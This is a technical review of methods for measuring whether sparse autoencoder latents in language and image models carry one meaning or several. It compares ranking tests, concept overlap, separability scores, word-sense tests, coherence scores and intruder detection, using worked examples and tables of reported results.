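If an examination flags 20% of latents as mixed, detects half of the mixed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, then 25% of latents are mixed. If it wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the same result is consistent with no mixed latents. Researchers could estimate both error rates on synthetic data, but the rates might differ in a real model.

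Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, come close to re-examining latents thought to have one meaning. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with openly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1, and they report unusual activation behaviour and latents on similar themes that were hard to tell apart. They analysed the interpretability of some of the latents they found. Such cases can show that an apparently clean latent activates unexpectedly, but only a random sample can show how often this happens. The latent in the title may not count as mixed by every standard, because "coffee" and "coffins", though unrelated in meaning, begin with the same four letters.

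Under Ronge and colleagues' working definition, an interpretable latent must activate reliably when a concept is present, and changing the latent must change that concept in the model's output. A latent could meet both conditions for coffee and still activate on coffins, because neither condition requires it to stay inactive when the concept is absent.

### How an incomplete label passes

A yes-or-no label test can miss a second meaning even if the judge makes no mistakes. Zhang and Wang's hypothetical latent for Socrates and Los Angeles is active so rarely that 100 random tokens have a 99% chance of containing neither subject. When they contain neither, the label "Socrates" scores 100%, as would any label for a subject missing from the sample, such as "knitting".

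Adding activating examples makes the test harder. With ten activating examples, split equally between Socrates and Los Angeles, and ten inactive ones, the label "Socrates" correctly classifies 15 of 20. If Los Angeles accounts for only a tenth of the activations, the label correctly classifies about 19. If the activating examples come from the strongest activations, and those all mention Socrates, it correctly classifies all 20.

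Latents that are active on nearly every token have the opposite problem. A random sample contains almost no inactive tokens, so the test can't detect a label that is too broad.

A more complete label doesn't solve the problem, because "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would score 100% on any of these tests even though the latent is mixed. Zhang and Wang conclude that automated label scores measure whether a description can convey a latent's concepts, not how many concepts the latent has. Some scoring methods don't limit the length of the explanation, which makes it easy to list several meanings.

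The share of units with good labels therefore does not measure the share with one meaning. Zhang and Wang describe an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of them, or 0.33%, had a label that scored 0.8 or higher. Some of those 1,000 may have several meanings that fit into one label, and some of the rest may have one meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe.

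### Ranking examples by strength

Zhang and Wang propose a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), in which the judge has to order examples by how strongly they activate the latent. The test also separates latents by dominance. A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x})}$$

If three latents are active on a token at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is its average over all tokens. This also depends heavily on how often the latent is active, since its dominance is 0 on tokens where it is inactive.

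A latent's share of the activation matters because a few latents supply far more than others. Across the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang studied, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some dictionaries they supplied more than 30%. Each dictionary had thousands of latents, so a plain average over latents gives these ten almost no weight.

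The test divides a dictionary's eligible latents into quarters by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. For each latent, an explainer model reads the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, with the most active token marked but no activation strengths shown, and writes a label. The test sorts the remaining passages into a strong group (the next 20), a middle group (the 20 after that) and a weak group (the 20 weakest).

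The judge then answers 20 questions. For each one, it sees the label and one passage from each group, and it gets credit only for ranking all three passages correctly. Random guessing would succeed one time in six, or about 17%, while a judge that always recognises the weakest passage but guesses between the other two would score 50%.

A judge can't do well by always predicting that the latent is inactive, because every question includes strong activations. Zhang and Wang checked the test on 80 synthetic latents. For each, they compared the correct label with one that swapped strong and middle activations but was right about where the latent was active. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 latents. A method that predicts activations in bands did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

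However, the test leaves out rare latents. A typical run uses 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, and a latent is eligible only if it is active in at least 80 passages (5%). The Socrates-and-Los-Angeles latent would be active on two or three tokens in such a run, so the test would never examine it. Even the latents in the "least dominant" quarter are fairly common.

### The most dominant latents score slightly lower

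Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and sampled more than 28,000 latents, mostly from small language models. On average, the judge ranked the three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the other three quarters.

The gap is 2.3 points, or about half a question out of 20. With this many autoencoders, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation between them (a standardised effect of 0.28). The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the autoencoders, compared with the 50% or so expected if dominance made no difference. The 65.2% includes autoencoders where the difference was tiny.

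The gap also depends on the design of the autoencoder:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Average of the other three | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (keeps the largest activations in a batch of tokens) | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 |
| Top-K | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal (changes the sparsity penalty during training) | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 |
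| JumpReLU (a latent must pass a learned threshold) | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 |
| Gated (decides separately whether and how strongly to activate) | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 |

The last two gaps were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that these autoencoders were not sparse enough. The median Gated autoencoder had 1,383 latents active per token, more than the number of dimensions in the model's activation vector, so no latent could be very dominant. The gap also varied between model families, from −6.3 points for one set of Pythia autoencoders to +2.7 for a set trained on GPT-2 small.

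The average gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels, when they compared latents that were active about equally often, and when they combined two explainer models with two judges on six autoencoders. They also found lower scores for dominant latents in autoencoders for some larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Two checks on synthetic data didn't use a judge. In the first, Zhang and Wang trained 105 autoencoders on data made from 128 known concepts. They correlated each latent's activations with each concept, then subtracted the second-highest correlation from the highest. A latent that correlates at 0.9 with one concept and 0.1 with the next has a difference of 0.8, and one that correlates equally with its top two concepts has a difference of 0. In 71 of the 105 autoencoders (68%), the difference was significantly smaller for the most dominant quarter of latents.

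The second check covered 210 autoencoders and measured whether each latent's activations fell within a single concept. Dominant latents again did worse. JumpReLU autoencoders had shown this deficit most consistently in the first check, in 15 of 15 cases, although they hadn't shown it on real models. Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the real JumpReLU autoencoders being less sparse.

The synthetic results are the best evidence that dominant latents are more mixed, because the experimenters knew the true concepts. But the rate of mixing in synthetic data depends on the concepts and correlations the experimenters chose, so these results don't show how often latents are mixed in language models.

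### What a low ranking score can mean

A low DAME score can come from a bad label. The explainer and the judge were the same small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the explainer saw only 20 passages. If the explainer mislabeled a latent with one clear meaning, the judge would rank the passages badly.

A correct label can also score badly, because it may not explain how strongly the latent activates. Suppose latent 812 responds to any cord pulled tight, at strengths that vary for reasons the label doesn't cover. All three passages in a question would then fit the label equally well, so the judge could only guess their order and would score about 17%.

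If latent 812 is instead mixed, with strong activations on sailing and weak ones on surgery, and is labeled "sailing", the judge will correctly rank the surgical passage last and guess the order of the other two. The mixed latent will score about 50%, three times as high as the clean one.

Dominant latents may be especially hard to label. Some are probably dense latents like those Sun and colleagues studied, whose examples share no subject even when the latent has a single function. A score based on labels can't distinguish these latents from mixed ones.

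Zhang and Wang describe their dominant latents as "functionally polysemantic", but they also caution that label scores don't measure how many concepts a latent represents. It is safer to interpret the 2.3-point gap with that caution in mind. The finding would justify checking a dictionary's most dominant latents first, but not concluding that most of them are mixed.

### Latents that several known concepts share

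Another approach is to start from a fixed list of concepts and check whether they share latents. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Their concepts came from five labelled text collections, covering parts of speech, types of names, news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia article.

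For each concept, they listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation. They divided the number of latents that appeared on all the lists by the number that appeared on at least one. They did the same for the coordinates of the model's own activation vector, which they call neurons.

For the four parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the overlap was about 38% for neurons and 18% for latents in the smaller dictionary. The larger dictionary had less overlap than the smaller one on all five collections, and again had less when Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the comparison with every latent that was active at all.

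The 18% is a share of the combined lists, so between about 18 and 37 of each concept's 80 latents appear on all four lists, depending on how the rest of the lists overlap. Four random lists of 80 from 16,000 latents would almost never all share even one latent, so the overlap is real.

This measure does not give the share of mixed latents, for three reasons. First, the 80 latents are about 0.5% of the dictionary, and choosing them by average activation favours latents that are often active. Second, a latent can be on all four lists and have a single meaning. For example, a latent for formal writing would be active on both nouns and verbs. Third, the measure misses some mixed latents. It requires all four concepts, so it would not count a latent that mixes only nouns and verbs, and a latent that mixes sailing and surgery might not appear on any part-of-speech list.

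The overlap is also hard to compare between collections because it counts only latents shared by every concept. In the encyclopedia collection, a latent has to be on all 14 lists to count, so the overlap of only about 9% for neurons doesn't mean they are four times cleaner there than in the part-of-speech test.

### Telling concepts apart by activation strength

Fereidouni and colleagues consider overlap too crude, because a latent may be active for two concepts at clearly different strengths. They therefore propose a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different several distributions are. For each latent, they take the distribution of its activations on each of the *k* concepts, and average these distributions into a mixture *M*. The score is

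$$\sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where *f*ᵢ is the distribution for concept *i* and *H* is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The score is 0 if the latent's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

For example, a latent that is only ever weakly or strongly active might be scored on two concepts, sports and business. If sports texts always activate it strongly and business texts always weakly, the score is 1. If sports texts activate it strongly 75% of the time and business texts 25% of the time, the mixture has an entropy of 1 and each concept's distribution has an entropy of 0.81, so the score is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.43.

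The table gives the average score over all neurons or latents for Gemma-2-2B:

| Concepts | Neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of names | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Latents separate the concepts better than neurons do, and the larger dictionary separates them better than the smaller one. Fereidouni and colleagues also found higher scores for latents than for neurons in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

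The separability score doesn't measure whether a latent has one meaning. If latent 812 activates at 7.5 on sailing and 1.1 on surgery, its activations on the two topics don't overlap, so its score is close to 1. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a latent might still count as monosemantic, since its activation strength reveals which concept is present, but it is mixed by the definition used here. A latent that responds only to commas has one meaning, but it would activate in the same way on sport and business, so its score for these topics would be close to 0.

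Rare latents may also raise the average. The score is set to 1 whenever all of a latent's activations belong to one concept, so a latent active on only one text always scores 1. A latent active on three random texts from four equally common news topics has a 6% chance of scoring 1. Larger and sparser dictionaries usually have more rare latents, so unless the calculation excludes them, the average score of these dictionaries would rise even if no latent became cleaner.

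This might explain an apparent conflict with earlier results. Fereidouni and colleagues also tested a denser version of each dictionary. The denser version had 285 active latents per token instead of 116 for the smaller dictionary, and 197 instead of 93 for the larger one. The sparser version had the higher separability score in all ten comparisons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, found signs of more mixing in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries when fewer than about 200 latents were active. The two studies used different dictionaries and measures, so the conflict may not be real.

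Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept at a time from the model without harming the others, using four methods that suppress only part of a unit's activity. Across datasets and models, higher separability scores went with more selective removal (a correlation of 0.77). However, the comparison included neurons as well as latents, and latents had both higher separability and more selective removal, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two kinds of unit.

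### Words with several senses

The word-sense test by Minegishi and colleagues, called PS-Eval, comes closer to asking about mixing directly. Half of its sentence pairs use a shared word in the same sense and half in different senses, and the most active latent on the word can be the same or different, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Same sense in both sentences | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
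| Same top latent | Correct | The latent covers both senses |
| Different top latents | One sense has several latents | Correct |

Specificity, the share of different-sense pairs with different top latents, is the figure most relevant to mixing. Minegishi and colleagues found higher specificity for the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other words, than for the rest of the same layer. This makes sense if the surrounding words reveal the sense of "space".

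They rank autoencoder designs overall by a different measure, the F1 score, which balances recall and precision. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs that have the same top latent. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same sense. Standard ReLU autoencoders scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then Top-K.

A dictionary that mixes word senses can have the same F1 score as one that separates them. Suppose one dictionary always has the same top latent for a word, whatever its sense, and so mixes the senses of every ambiguous word. Its recall is 100% and its precision 50%, for an F1 score of 0.67. A second dictionary mixes no senses, but has different top latents for half of the same-sense pairs. Its recall is 50% and its precision 100%, so its F1 score is also 0.67.

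Zhang and Wang describe an example of the splitting that lowers recall. In a dictionary for a small Pythia model, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The two are rarely active on the same token, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one changed the model's predictions in a similar way. A test that requires one latent to cover all these words would penalise the dictionary, although neither latent is mixed.

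The word-sense test also uses only the most active latent. If the top latent represents the written word "space" and the second represents the sense, the dictionary fails the test even though it distinguishes the senses. Minegishi and colleagues also found that accuracy improved with dictionary size but then levelled off. One possible explanation is that some ambiguous words keep the same top latent for different senses even in the largest dictionaries.

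### How alike are a latent's examples?

The remaining measures don't need labels or a list of concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes a score for image models that compares which other latents are active on the images that activate a given latent. For each pair of these images, it divides the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one, then averages over pairs. If one image activates latents A, B, C and D and another activates A, B, E and F, the pair scores 2/6, or 0.33.

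A latent with one meaning should tend to be active alongside the same other latents. For example, a latent for birds' wings should often be active with latents for beaks and feathers.

The paper mainly criticizes the MonoSemanticity score, which compares images using a separate encoder. Some encoders place all images close together. Two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, another image model. The same latents therefore got their highest MonoSemanticity scores when CLIP was the encoder, regardless of how clean they were.

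In one DINOv3 dictionary, two latents had MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3, although one responded to islands and musical instruments and the other to animals, textures, boats and food. Their coherence scores were 0.12 and 0.05 respectively, which better matches the impression that the second is more mixed. Across dictionaries, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, so the choice of score can considerably change how latents rank.

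The coherence score is also distorted, because every pair of images shares at least the latent being scored. If each image activates ten latents and a pair shares no others, the pair still scores 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127, or about 0.008. In the paper, Top-K dictionaries with ten active latents scored higher than those with more, and their higher minimum may explain part of the difference.

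A latent with one meaning also scores badly if it appears in varied settings. A latent for the colour red, for example, would fire alongside different latents on fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets. The paper doesn't set a cutoff below which a latent counts as mixed, so the scores can be used to rank latents but not to work out what share of them are mixed.

Intruder detection is closer to what a human reader does. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposes ways to score latents without first writing a label. In an intruder test, a person or a language model sees several examples that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't. O'Mahony and colleagues gave their participants a similar task with groups of images.

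Asking a reader to pick out the one text that doesn't activate the latent avoids the problem of bad labels, since nobody writes one. But this test is weak at finding rare second meanings. Suppose each question includes four activating examples. If a second meaning accounts for 2% of activations, about 92% of questions show only the main meaning, and the latent will look almost perfectly clean. If the second meaning accounts for half of activations, only one question in eight shows a single meaning, but a reader shown two sailing texts, two surgical texts and a recipe may still correctly pick the recipe. A reader can also fail on a latent with one meaning if the examples share something subtle, such as a grammatical role.

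### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Units tested | What counts against a latent or dictionary | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by strength (DAME) | Fairly common latents in over 600 dictionaries | The label doesn't predict the order of strengths | 61.8% for the most dominant quarter, 64.1% for the rest | Bad labels, and labels unrelated to strength |
| Shared top latents | The 80 most active latents per concept | A latent is among the most active for every concept | About 18% of the combined part-of-speech lists (16,000 latents) | General latents with one meaning |
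| Separability | Latents and neurons, averaged | Activations look alike for different concepts | 0.43 to 0.65 (16,000 latents), 0.45 to 0.71 (65,000) | Mixed latents with different strengths score well |
| Word senses (PS-Eval) | The top latent on an ambiguous word | Two senses have the same top latent | ReLU best, then JumpReLU, then Top-K | F1 also penalises splitting |
| Activation coherence | Latents in image models | Examples have few other active latents in common | Correlation with the MonoSemanticity score from 0.22 to 0.93 | One concept in varied settings |
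| Intruder detection | One latent at a time | A reader can't find the example that doesn't belong | A share of correct answers, not a rate of mixing | Rare second meanings seldom appear |

The measures can rank the same types of autoencoder differently. In the word-sense test, standard ReLU autoencoders did best and Top-K did worst. On DAME, averaged over all four quarters, Top-K scored about 63%, ReLU 61% and JumpReLU 58%. Differences in the language models, sparsity and training text could account for this, but the word-sense test also covers one latent on one word, whereas DAME measures how well a description predicts activation strengths across many passages.

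Three versions of latent 812 show how the measures could give conflicting results for a single dictionary. In the first, sailing activates the latent strongly and surgery activates it weakly. In the second, sailing and surgery activate it over the same range of strengths. In the third, a cord pulled tight activates it, over the same range of strengths in sailing and surgery. The table gives the scores to expect if each label is accurate, though possibly incomplete.

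| Latent 812 | Label | Yes-or-no test on strong examples | Ranking by strength | Separability of sailing and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, unequal strengths | "Sailing" | 100% | About 50% | Near 1 |
| Mixed, equal strengths | "Sailing or surgery" | 100% | About 17% | Near 0 |
| One meaning, equal strengths | "A cord pulled tight" | 100% | About 17% | Near 0 |

The first latent is mixed but has the best scores. The other two have identical scores, although only one of them is mixed. Moving the cutoff for any of these three measures can't give the right count, because any cutoff would include both of the last two latents or neither. Counting the mixed ones would require testing each latent in the sample on new text. For example, text about a parcel tied tightly with string should activate only the third.
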